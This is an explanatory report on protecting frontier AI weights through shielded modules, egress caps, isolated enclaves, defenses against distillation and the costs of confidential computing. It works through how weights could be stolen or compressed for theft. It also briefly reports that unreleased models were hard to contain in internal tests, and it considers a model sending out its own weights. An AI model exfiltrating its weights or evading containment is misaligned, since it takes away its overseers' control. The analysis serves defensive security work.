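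A designer can split the coolant flow among narrower metal tubes and weld each tube to the shield around its full circumference. One rack would need about 35 one-centimeter-wide tubes in each direction. The narrow tubes need stronger pumps and clog more easily. Plastic pipe and rubber hose cannot be used where the coolant crosses the wall because radio waves pass through them.

Power lines are metal, so they can carry signals out of the module however small the hole they pass through. Each conductor needs a filter that lets the 50- or 60-hertz supply through and blocks higher frequencies. The Adamo module has up to four 30-amp outlets for its racks. A single Vera Rubin rack on a three-phase 480-volt supply draws about 270 amps in each conductor, so its filters have to be far larger, and they also give off heat. Filters don't hide slow changes in the module's power use, which could show an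 observer when the model is busy. Batteries inside the module can smooth out these changes.

### From one rack to a gigawatt

One rack may be enough for a small inference service. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists 331 terabytes of GPU memory for 16 racks, or almost 21 terabytes per rack. A two-terabyte model would take up about a tenth of that, leaving the rest for users' conversations. A second rack would keep the service running if the first failed.

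Larger sites need many more modules. Supermicro allows 5 megawatts (MW) of site power for 16 racks. The racks use up to 3.6 MW, which leaves 1.4 MW for networking, storage and cooling. The table uses that ratio and an assumed module size of about 1 MW for computing, enough for four Vera Rubin racks.

| Site | Vera Rubin racks | Four-rack modules | Adamo-sized cooling systems for the same heat |
|---|---|---|---|
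| Small inference service | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| 10 MW site | 32 | 8 | About 410 |
| 1 GW campus | 3,200 | 800 | About 41,000 |

The last column only shows the amount of heat, because one rack can't be split among 13 modules. A site with eight large modules, plus one or two for storage and networking, would be manageable. With 800 modules, the site would need 800 shielded doors and alarm systems, and there would be thousands of pipes and cables to inspect.

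Makers of ordinary modular data centers handle this scale with larger modules. Vertiv sells 12.5 MW pods, so a gigawatt would take 80. Even its 1 MW MegaMod can be 26.5 meters long and 24 meters wide, so it has to travel in sections. If a shielded module came in sections, crews would have to join the shielding at every seam and test it again on site, losing part of the benefit of building it in a factory.

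#### Training across several modules

Modules that run separate copies of a model for inference need to send each other little data. In training, accelerators in every module work on the same copy and have to combine their changes to the weights, often after every step. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per change, each module might have to send about two terabytes per step. An 800-gigabit-per-second link would take 20 seconds to send that much, and a step should usually be shorter, so the modules would need many such links. Some training methods reduce this traffic by having the modules combine their changes less often.

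The links are fairly easy to run through the shielding because optical fiber does not conduct electricity and fits through a narrow metal tube. But a link that carries two terabytes of changes in 20 seconds could carry the whole model out just as fast. A low speed limit on these links would stop the training, so the developer has to put all the modules and the cables between them inside one protected area. That means building most of a secure campus, which reduces the benefit of putting each group of racks in its own steel box.

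### Modules in service, and on order

The most ambitious public specification for a secure AI module is *Project TitanCore*, a request from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) with a May 2026 deadline. DIU wants stationary modules of about 1 MW, each with space for up to ten racks. The racks would use 150 kW each at first and up to 250 kW later, so a module could power only four to six of them at full load. The modules should link together into systems of up to about 10 MW, with protection against stray signals at the joints and a path to accreditation for Top Secret work. DIU also wants a mobile version of about 250 kW that fits in a military cargo plane and can start work within 96 hours of arrival.

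TitanCore would protect the government's secrets, but not necessarily a developer's weights. DIU wants the government alone to control the encryption keys, with no vendor access to readable data. If that rule covered the key to a model's weights, the developer would have to trust the government with the weights.

Products already on the market are smaller. Vertiv offers US agencies AI modules of up to 100 kW, less than one GB200 rack draws, and says they meet ICD 705. Armada describes its Galleon modules as "accreditable" under the same directive, which does not mean they have been accredited. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Armada has put one on a US Navy warship, where it processes drone data. DefenseScoop's *AWS, Anduril debut new tactical data center offering* (2026) describes Menace-I, a rugged mobile data center from the defense company Anduril that troops already use and that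 now comes with Amazon's cloud hardware. These examples show that modules can work in harsh places, but rugged construction does not by itself protect against espionage.

No frontier developer is publicly known to keep its leading model's weights in a hardened module. In the nearest public case, Google Cloud's generative AI models transcribed, translated and summarized material for the US Air Force on a disconnected appliance during an exercise. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude was one of the few language models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks before a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but this approval does not mean that the weights were in a module.

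### Choosing between a module and a building

A module makes most sense where the model fits in a few racks and the developer cannot trust, or cannot wait for, a local building. It could suit an embassy, a military base, a customer with very sensitive records, or a test site for a model that its developer does not want on ordinary servers. A module is still risky in a country whose government might want the weights, because that government can take the entire module.

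Training and large public services belong in a hardened building. They need thousands of racks, fast links among them and regular repairs, and the same guards, shielding and inspection rooms can serve all the racks in a building. An existing military perimeter could help by giving guards more time to respond, though it would not make the data center secure inside. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) announced negotiations for commercial data centers on two bases, including a project on about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas.

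The small modules that cannot cool an AI rack may still be useful on such a campus. A service that stores and releases keys needs only a few ordinary servers, which fit easily within 17.6 kW, as do the machines that sign approved software. A developer could put these machines in a shielded module inside the larger building. The module's walls and locks would then add a second layer of protection for the keys to all the weights outside it.

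## How can a model's answers leave a secure facility while its weights stay inside?

A model's answer is usually a few kilobytes of text, while its weights take up terabytes. A developer can therefore limit the outgoing connection to a speed that is fast enough for answers but would make copying the weights take months. This cap, called an egress limit, works even against an attacker who controls every machine inside, provided the attacker cannot change the cap or carry a storage drive out of the facility.

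### How slow the connection has to be

A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes (TB), or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Sending it would take about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but about 185 days at one megabit per second.

Answers need much less bandwidth than weights. A token of English text takes roughly four bytes, or 32 bits, so a one-megabit-per-second connection can carry about 31,000 tokens a second. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, which is faster than people read, the connection can serve about 600 users at once.

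| Cap on outgoing data | Tokens per second | Time to send 2 TB | After 16-fold compression | After 100-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 310 million | 27 minutes | 100 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 100 Mbit/s | 3.1 million | 44 hours | 2.8 hours | 27 minutes |
| 1 Mbit/s | 31,000 | 185 days | 12 days | 44 hours |
| 10 kbit/s | 310 | 51 years | 3.2 years | 185 days |

The last two columns use the range of compression that *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) found attackers could achieve with little loss of quality. Developers normally compress a model so that it runs quickly, but a thief has to unpack the file only once and can use a very slow method. A model that its developer already stores at one byte per weight may shrink less than these figures suggest, but even 16-fold compression shortens the theft from half a year to 12 days.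 To make the theft take half a year despite 100-fold compression, the developer would have to lower the cap to 10 kilobits per second, enough for about six users.

The calculation also holds only for a single outgoing connection. If a developer runs the model at 100 sites, each capped at one megabit per second, together they can send 100 megabits per second. A thief who controls all of them can take a different hundredth of the weights from each and finish in 44 hours without compression. The developer has to set one cap for all copies combined, or make sure that a single break-in cannot reach several sites.

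A patient thief might use only a tenth of a one-megabit connection to avoid standing out among normal answers. Sending the uncompressed weights would then take five years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. With 16-fold compression it would take 116 days, so someone would have to notice the theft before then. Thiergart and colleagues propose that staff monitor the volume and pattern of outgoing traffic and look for data hidden in ordinary-looking answers. They treat the bandwidth cap as a backup in case monitoring fails, and want it enforced in hardware because an attacker with administrator access could change a software setting.

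An egress limit does little to protect small secrets. A 256-bit key crosses a one-megabit-per-second connection in about a quarter of a millisecond. If an encrypted copy of the weights is in ordinary cloud storage, a thief can download it at full speed and needs only the key from the secure facility. The developer has to keep the encrypted copies behind the limit too, or keep the key in hardware that never releases it. The limit also doesn't help with the compact algorithmic ideas that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want to protect, since one of those can leak in a brief conversation.

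#### The dispute among RAND's experts

The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report had a "heated debate" about limiting output. Some considered it extremely useful and thought it would barely affect legitimate users. Others thought it would fail to stop theft and would severely harm legitimate use.

Both groups could be right about different services. Six hundred simultaneous users is enough for a research team or a government office. A public service with a million simultaneous users, at the same 50 tokens a second, sends out 1.6 gigabits of answers every second. At that rate, the whole two-terabyte model could be sent out in 2.8 hours, so any cap on the service as a whole that allows the answers through is too high to protect the weights. Images use up capacity faster than text, since a one-megabyte picture takes eight seconds to send at one megabit per second.

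A public service can still cap each machine's outbound data rate separately. A rack serving 1,000 users needs 1.6 megabits per second, and at that rate a thief who controls only that rack would need 116 days to send out the uncompressed weights. The cap is much less useful against an intruder who takes over the software that manages all the racks than against one who breaks into a single rack.

Brown and colleagues also studied defenses that could supplement a cap, such as making weights harder to compress or find on a server, and adding forensic watermarks, hidden marks that identify a stolen copy. They found watermarks effective and cheap. A watermark might deter a company that wants to sell a product based on the stolen model, but an intelligence agency that runs the model in secret has little reason to worry about one.

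### Weight Enclaves

The SL5 Task Force's draft standard relies on an egress limit inside a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Thiergart and colleagues call the outer part of this network the SL5 Network. It can link several buildings, including offices in a city such as San Francisco, if each one meets the draft's facility rules. Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic.

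The Weight Enclaves are inside this network. They contain every machine that works directly with the protected weights, whether for training, inference, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) or research into how the model works internally. An enclave runs only code that staff have tested and signed, so researchers cannot experiment there in interactive coding sessions, as they might on an ordinary cluster.

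A researcher in an office on the outer network can send the model a question. The model computes the answer in the enclave, and the answer crosses the capped boundary to the researcher's screen. It goes no further by network, because the SL5 Network has no machines that the public can reach. The draft describes how to use a frontier model securely within a company, which is easier than selling access to it.

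The draft lets each developer set the cap on output speed, which should depend on the model's size and on how long a theft would have to take to be impractical. It also says that developers need other controls if the model is not much larger than the output they have to send. To reduce that output, software in the enclave can remove the model's reasoning text and send only the final answer, or combine many results into a summary. The protected model can also write a short experiment plan for less capable models outside the enclave to carry out.

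Much of the code in such a company would come from AI models, and people could not review all of it in time. Under the draft, this code can run on confined machines with few privileges in the outer network, where it has no direct access to the weights. This is a sensible compromise because only the relatively small amount of code that needs direct access to the weights has to go through slow review.

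Incoming data is also dangerous because a document or training set can contain text that an attacker wrote to manipulate the model. Under the draft, new data goes to a physically separate staging area for automated screening, and people review at least a sample of what the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that even the best available screening is inadequate against a sophisticated attacker.

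#### Training at several sites

Developers increasingly want to spread training over several data centers, but the draft makes this very difficult. Each Weight Enclave must fit in one facility, and developers may not connect two enclaves directly by network. They must use encrypted drives for any transfer that exceeds the cap.

Like linked modules, the sites have to combine their changes to the weights. For the two-trillion-weight model, one full exchange at two bytes per change is 4 TB in each direction. Sending that through a one-megabit exit would take about a year. A courier who takes it to the other site on drives in eight hours averages 1.1 gigabits per second, so the main problem with drives is delay rather than capacity. If the sites exchanged drives after every step, at one exchange a day, a training run of 100,000 steps would take 274 years.

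The sites would have to work separately for long periods and combine their changes rarely. Thiergart and colleagues give a speculative example in which sites doing reinforcement learning exchange changes on physical drives once a day. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, and each site can generate many attempts without help from the others. The Task Force says that training across sites may still be infeasible under these rules. It has not settled whether long-distance links could be secure enough against a state to make the drives unnecessary.

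Drives also make it possible again to remove the whole model at once, so the developer depends on encrypting the drive, keeping the keys away from the courier, and guarding the drive in transit. A developer that expects to need SL5 for training has a good reason to build one very large site instead of several smaller ones.

### RAND's secure inference data center

The secure inference data center that RAND proposed in August 2026 would run trained models but not train any. RAND's method starts from that narrow purpose and works down to the center's circuits, leaving out any feature the purpose does not require.

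The design divides the data center into partitions with strict rules about what can pass between them. For example, an attacker who takes over a machine that receives questions should not thereby gain access to the machine that holds the weights.

Some of the connections are data diodes, devices that carry data in only one direction. A typical diode is an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. The receiving end has no transmitter, so changing the software cannot make data flow backward. If questions came in through one diode and answers left through another, an attacker could not use the incoming line to extract anything. The outgoing diode would still carry whatever the machines behind it sent, including weights, so it would need an egress limit like any other exit.

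RAND would also use formal methods to prove mathematically that the components that most need to be trustworthy, and the protocols that connect the partitions, meet their specifications. Small, simple designs are easier to prove correct, which is another reason to leave features out. But a proof does not show that the factory built the chip as designed or that the specification covers every kind of leak, so the center would still need equipment inspections and shielding against stray signals.

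RAND says that such a center would be practical only in some settings, because its software is fixed, its connections are limited and entry is restricted. The intended users, in fields such as national security and emergency response, may accept the inconvenience to get a model that an enemy cannot steal or manipulate.

Some of these users would want isolation even if they had no interest in protecting a developer's weights. In *Securing Intelligence*, a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) recommend AI on isolated networks for defense, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. They are concerned that a cloud provider can see its customers' questions. A single isolated center could protect both the customer's questions and the developer's weights, but the two parties would still have to agree on who controls the keys.

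#### Why the dates for SL5 differ

RAND wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible", but it says builders can create these SL5 centers today. The SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. Much of the disagreement arises because the systems have to do different things.

| Statement | What the system has to do | When SL5 is possible |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Protect a company's weights, including those of models that answer the public over the internet | Not yet |
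| SL5 Task Force, March 2026 | Protect training, research and internal use on an isolated network | 2028 or 2029 |
| RAND, August 2026 | Protect trained models that run fixed software with limited connections | Now, with proven technology |

In 2024, RAND assumed that a frontier model would normally have to be available online. It did not think standard products could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. For public models to reach SL5, it wanted developers to have new devices similar to hardware security modules but built for machine learning. The Task Force's design avoids the internet connection but has to accommodate researchers who constantly write new code. RAND's new center has neither the connection nor the constant new code, so engineers can verify its software thoroughly before it opens.

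RAND and the Task Force differ in scope, but the Task Force also sets a more demanding test of readiness. When RAND says that builders can create these centers today, it means that the technology exists. It recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so its claim rests on engineering judgment, not on experience with a finished center. The Task Force wants developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, which requires the buildings, chips and trained staff to be in place already.

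A center built for a national security agency would presumably have that agency's help, which a private company could not count on. RAND's center also does not protect any copies of the weights left where the developer trained the model.

### Copying a model through its answers

A customer can use a model's answers for distillation even if the weights never leave the facility. The customer has to be able to read those answers, although Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) describes inference inside a trusted execution environment as completely invisible to the outside world.

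In the simplest form of distillation, the copier sends many questions to the original model (the teacher) and trains another model (the student) to give the same answers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) notes that this is especially attractive for models that write out their reasoning, because they took so much effort and money to develop. Training on the reasoning text copies abilities considerably better than training on answers alone, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026).

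Distillation copies less of a model than stealing its weights does. The copier still needs a base model, chips and engineers, and the student model learns mainly what the copier asked about. But an egress limit barely hinders distillation. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per answer, 16 million answers come to 64 gigabytes, about a thirtieth of the two-terabyte model in the earlier calculation. The copier also receives them as an ordinary customer, through the channel the developer built for answers.

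#### The 2026 cases

Most of the detailed public evidence of distillation comes from Anthropic. The company made its first large set of accusations of the year in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In June it accused operators linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). A much larger figure for Alibaba followed in September, reported in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The same month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

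| Accusation | Accused | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | More than 16 million exchanges; about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
| Anthropic, June | Operators linked to Alibaba | About 28 million responses |
| Anthropic, September | Operators linked to Alibaba, May to July | More than 151 million exchanges; more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts; nearly 3 million exchanges a day at the peak |
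| NSA, CISA and FBI, September | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, since at least late 2024 | Billions of tokens in millions of exchanges |

The two figures for Alibaba may cover some of the same traffic, so adding them could count some exchanges twice. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, writes that Anthropic's September report counted almost 200 million exchanges in five campaigns. About three-quarters of these exchanges were in the campaign Anthropic attributed to Alibaba.

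Distillers have used answers from some of the strongest models. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), says that only one of its misuse cases involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and that case was distillation. The US agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has complained. According to the law and policy site Just Security, it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

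These are accusations by competitors and by a government that wants to stay ahead of China. Alibaba did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian considers the allegations an attempt to hold back China's progress and points out that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate and uses it to make smaller versions of its own models. Its complaint is about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service, which Tian's argument does not cover.

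The dates in the government's advisory are also puzzling, because it says DeepSeek took data from a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. The agencies may just have been careless with the dates, and several independent complaints make it likely that large campaigns took place. It is harder to establish how much the campaigns helped. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, but they support this with a count of exchanges, which measures the copiers' effort rather than the improvement in their models.

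### Making distillation harder

Developers can check who is opening an account and watch how customers use it. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for new accounts that immediately run at maximum capacity, subscriptions with disproportionately heavy use, and traffic on the scale of a large business. Even late detection is useful, because a copier needs continued access to collect more answers and closing the accounts stops the collection.

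According to the agencies, the accused companies avoid these checks by spreading their requests across the developers' own services, cloud providers, resellers that remove information about the user, and a gray market of proxies called "transfer stations". When a developer blocks one route, the accused companies' software automatically switches to another. No single developer, cloud provider or reseller sees the whole campaign, so the agencies want them to compare what they find.

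Rate limits force someone copying a model to open more accounts but may not do much else. In the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, the average works out to about 470 exchanges per account per day, and about 860 on the busiest day. A programmer whose coding agent calls the model continually could plausibly send as many, so a limit low enough to stop the campaign would also affect honest customers. In the February cases, accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges in total, so a daily limit would have caught even less.

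Some copying involves no suspicious account, because the copier buys conversations that other people have had with the model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thinks direct campaigns may be simple enough to stop but finds these purchases much harder to deal with. The seller may have been a real customer with real questions, in which case the developer sees nothing unusual.

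Many developers withhold a model's full reasoning. Anthropic normally shows users a summary, although Сизов reports that some campaigns tricked the model into revealing more. Withholding the reasoning may protect a model less than it appears to, even when nobody gets around it. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that copiers could improve a student model's reasoning as much with data readily available from current services as with the full hidden text. The paper concludes that a defense probably fails if copiers can reconstruct the approximate reasoning from what is revealed.

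Most researchers had tested defenses immediately after distillation, but a copier can keep training the student with reinforcement learning, and some defenses that look effective at first fail after this extra training. The paper suggests that working on whole batches of requests is a more promising defense. This fits the 2026 campaigns, in which the volume and coordination of the requests were more revealing than any single question.

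The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected copiers so that they are less useful for training. Honest customers may receive the altered answers too. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) tested an earlier method, Antidistillation Sampling, and found that it sometimes made the model switch languages partway through its reasoning about an English question. The final answers could still be correct, so a test that checked only those would have missed the fault, but it is serious for a customer who reads the reasoning to decide whether to trust an answer.

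Developers could instead rewrite the reasoning text to make it less useful for training, or place a hidden watermark in it, as *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* proposes. If the watermark shows up in a competitor's model, the developer has evidence of copying to take to a court or a government, but that model will keep working in the meantime.

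### Models that only the developer uses

A developer can avoid many of these difficulties by restricting a model to its own staff. A public service has to stay online, accept questions from strangers, and send out enormous numbers of answers, usually from copies of the weights at many sites. An internal model can run at one site, on an isolated network, and serve a few hundred vetted people with answers that fit under a one-megabit cap. A competitor cannot buy an account, so to collect answers it would have to recruit an employee or break in.

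Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 draft mainly for a developer that is close to automating its own AI research. They expect such a developer's best models to become more valuable for internal research than as products. If they are right, keeping the strongest model inside will cost less in lost sales than it would today.

A model withheld from customers can still be harmful. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reported that people at both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Mills's sources said the strongest unreleased models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes how it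 uses models itself. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow for more security.

The Weight Enclave design would help with one of these dangers, a model trying to send out its own weights, because the model would face the same cap as a human thief and could not run unsigned code in the enclave. But a model that does research also writes programs, recommends decisions and may help maintain the company's security software, all of which its developer wants it to do. An egress limit would not stop small harmful outputs. A malicious program of 10 kilobytes crosses a one-megabit-per-second connection in less than a tenth of a second, so the developer has to examine what the model produces as well as how much of it leaves. Thiergart and colleagues have left measures aimed specifically at misaligned models to later versions of the draft.

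## What do these protections cost?

Confidential computing slows accelerators down, so its cost grows with the amount of computing. Shielding, doors and guards cost money at every site. Whether it has one rack or thousands, the organization also has to pay for engineers, vetting and audits, and its research slows down. Lost speed and construction cost the most on a large campus, while the staff at a small site may cost more each year than the computers they protect.

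### Lost speed when a model answers questions

In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, with confidential computing on and off. They used rented Microsoft Azure machines with one NVIDIA H100 GPU each. Confidential computing cut throughput, the number of tokens produced per second, by 4.4% to 7.5%. The loss shrank with longer prompts and larger batches (more requests processed together), because the GPU then did more arithmetic for each command it received.

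In the study, which Intel supported, the team also ran Llama 2 on Intel processors without a GPU. TEEs reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased latency, the wait for each token, by up to 20%. When the team spread the work over two processors in one server, the overhead of Intel's TDX rose to between 12% and 24%. Processors can be cheaper for a small model with few users, because the confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token at the smallest batches. This price advantage disappeared at a batch size of 128.

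Other researchers have measured much larger losses. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reported a throughput overhead on one H200 of 62.8% at a batch size of 1 and 35.0% at a batch size of 64. The tests used Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size as Llama 2 7B. The paper's latency figures suggest that these percentages are relative to the slower, confidential run. If so, throughput fell by about 39% and 26% respectively, still more than three times the loss on the H100.

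#### Why the results differ so much

Software probably explains most of the difference. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for the confidential computing vendor Confidential.ai, traced the causes of the losses on NVIDIA's B200. Each command to start a small GPU program took about 12 microseconds longer because it had to cross an encrypted link. Their test program sent about 181 of these commands for each step of an answer, and each step took 2.4 times as long as it did without confidential computing. When they recorded all the commands in advance and sent them together as a CUDA graph, the slowdown fell to 4%.

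Confidential computing also adds a delay after each token. Normally, the software that schedules requests copies the token back to the processor while the GPU starts on the next one. Under confidential computing, the scheduler has to wait for the copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid measured a 34% to 39% loss of throughput from this wait in the standard version of SGLang, a program for serving models. They then moved the copy to a separate worker thread so that the scheduler could continue. With this patch, a server running a model with 72 billion weights lost under 1% of throughput across a range of batch sizes, and at most 6.5% with long questions and answers.

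Yin and Wang (2026) found a similar problem in vLLM, another serving program, in *The Serialized Bridge*. By default, vLLM tries to overlap transfers that confidential computing forces to happen one at a time. On one B300 handling 128 requests at once, Qwen3.6-27B produced 4,522 tokens per second without confidential computing and 3,550 with it. Changing one setting raised the speed with confidential computing to 4,104 and cut the loss from 21% to 9%. Yin and Wang work for the vendor Phala and ran most of their tests only once.

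If a model needs several GPUs, the traffic between them must also be encrypted. Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, and found that encryption reduced performance by about 3% on eight B200s and 1.5% on four. The four GPUs delivered 94% of the output of the eight, so spreading this model over more chips would have wasted money even without encryption. On eight GPUs, the loss was 14% for answers of 256 tokens but about 1% for answers of 2,048, because traffic is heaviest while the model processes the question.

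Verma and Drean (2026) report some of the largest losses in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*. They work for Tinfoil, which sells access to models running in TEEs. With standard vLLM on eight B300s, the model Kimi K2.6 kept 52% of its throughput when it served one request at a time and 70% with 32 requests and long prompts. Speculative decoding, a popular way to speed up answers by guessing several tokens ahead, roughly tripled the overhead on a single GPU because it adds trips across the encrypted link.

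NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance. Its own results for Qwen3.5-397B on a B300 server show losses of 1.0% to 7.5%, with an average of 3.9%. The loss was 2% or less in only two of the 14 settings.

| Hardware | Model and software | Requests at once | Throughput lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Llama 2 7B, vLLM | Various | 4.4–7.5% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| One H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, TensorRT-LLM | 1–64 | About 26–39% | Schambach and colleagues |
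| One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 16–64 | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid (vendor) |
| One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang | 1–32 | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid (vendor) |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned SGLang | 32 | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid (vendor) |
| One B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, standard vLLM | 128 | 21% | Yin and Wang (vendor) |
| Eight B300s | Kimi K2.6, standard vLLM | 1–32 | 30–48% | Verma and Drean (vendor) |
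| B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, tuned SGLang | 4–256 | 1.0–7.5% | NVIDIA (vendor) |

All the B200 and B300 figures come from companies that sell confidential computing or chips for it. These companies have a reason to report small losses, so the large losses they report with standard software are especially believable. The small losses they report with tuned software also have some support, since Verma and Drean measured an overhead of about 1% with a program that NVIDIA had adapted. A developer with good engineers can reasonably plan to lose about 5% of its output, while one that switches on confidential computing without tuning its software could lose a third.

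The percentage overhead can be higher on faster chips. With the same workload, Yin and Wang measured a performance loss of about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the faster B300, which speeds up the arithmetic but not the encrypted transfers. Verma and Drean likewise found more overhead on Blackwell than on the older Hopper chips. One reason is that Blackwell improves security by no longer exposing readable data to the switches between GPUs, so the switches can't help with the arithmetic. For the next generation, Rubin, NVIDIA promises "performance comparable to unencrypted models" in *Confidential AI Solutions*.

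Starting a server also takes longer. Schambach and colleagues measured only about 1.2 seconds for attestation of the processor and GPU, but loading the weights can take minutes. With vLLM's standard loader, Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, a 59-gigabyte file, onto a confidential B300. Their own loader, designed for confidential computing, took 8.4 seconds. Slow loading matters most when a server fails or a provider needs extra capacity quickly.

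### Lost speed in training

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the worst training slowdowns. With four GPUs, each training step took 8.68 times as long on average as without confidential computing, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. Combining the GPUs' messages into larger ones reduced the GPT-2-XL figure to about three times.

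These numbers are a poor guide to current machines. NVIDIA had not released the software for confidential training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption code and checked it against a single H100. In Verma and Drean's tests, Blackwell GPUs with encrypted links kept about 89% of their normal GPU-to-GPU bandwidth.

Tests on real eight-GPU servers show much smaller losses:

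| Hardware | Model | Kind of training | Throughput lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight B200s | Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion weights | Tuned settings | 10% | Asad and Grunseid (vendor) |
| Eight B200s | Dense model, 41 billion weights | 16-bit numbers | 12% | Asad and Grunseid (vendor) |
| Eight B200s | Dense model, 41 billion weights | 8-bit numbers | 19% | Asad and Grunseid (vendor) |
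| Eight H200s | Gemma 4 31B | Fine-tuning all weights | 18% | Verma and Drean (vendor) |
| Eight H200s | Gemma 4 31B | LoRA | 32% | Verma and Drean (vendor) |
| Eight B300s | Llama 3.3 70B | Fine-tuning all weights | 21% | Verma and Drean (vendor) |
| Eight B300s | Llama 3.3 70B | LoRA | 30% | Verma and Drean (vendor) |

LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights. Each step involves less arithmetic than full fine-tuning but almost as much coordination, so the fixed delays take up a larger share of the time.

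Asad and Grunseid attribute their entire loss of training throughput to encrypted communication between GPUs, which software patches cannot remove. A 90-day training run would take 102 days at a 12% loss and 114 days at a 21% loss. None of these tests used more than one server, but a frontier model trains on many. Traffic between servers loses its usual direct route to GPU memory, so large training runs may lose considerably more.

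### What cloud providers charge

Azure does not always list a higher price for confidential computing. In spring 2026, CloudPrice's *Standard NCC40ads H100 v5* listed a confidential machine with one H100 at $6.98 an hour in the East US 2 region. CloudPrice's *Standard NC40ads H100 v5* listed the same price there for the ordinary version, which has the same GPU, memory and number of virtual processors. The confidential machine cost $7.89 an hour in two other US regions.

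At equal hourly prices, lost speed raises the customer's bill. A 5% loss means renting machines for 5.3% more hours to produce the same output, and a 35% loss means 54% more. CloudPrice also lists less than a third as many disk operations per second for the confidential machine as for the ordinary one. According to Microsoft's *NCCads H100 v5 series*, in 2024 the confidential machine did not support live migration or updates that preserve memory, so maintenance was more likely to interrupt the model.

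Google charges extra for confidential virtual machines. For AMD's SEV technology, Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists a fee of about half a cent per virtual processor per hour, plus a smaller charge for each gigabyte of memory. A machine with 40 virtual processors and 320 gigabytes of memory would cost about 45 cents more per hour. These rates apply to machines without accelerators, but they suggest that the fee would be small compared with the cost of renting a GPU.

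### What the buildings cost

Adamo Security Group lists a 20-foot SCIF module from $225,000, or about $1,400 per square foot measured to the outside of the walls. Sales tax, moving the module around the site and stronger radio shielding cost extra. The module's cooling is far too weak for an AI rack, so the price is only a starting point for estimating the cost of a suitable enclosure.

Computers account for most of the cost of a large AI data center. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for the building, power and cooling equipment, labor and land. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports similar figures from the manufacturer Foxconn. A one-gigawatt installation would hold up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1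 million each, or roughly $32 billion for the racks.

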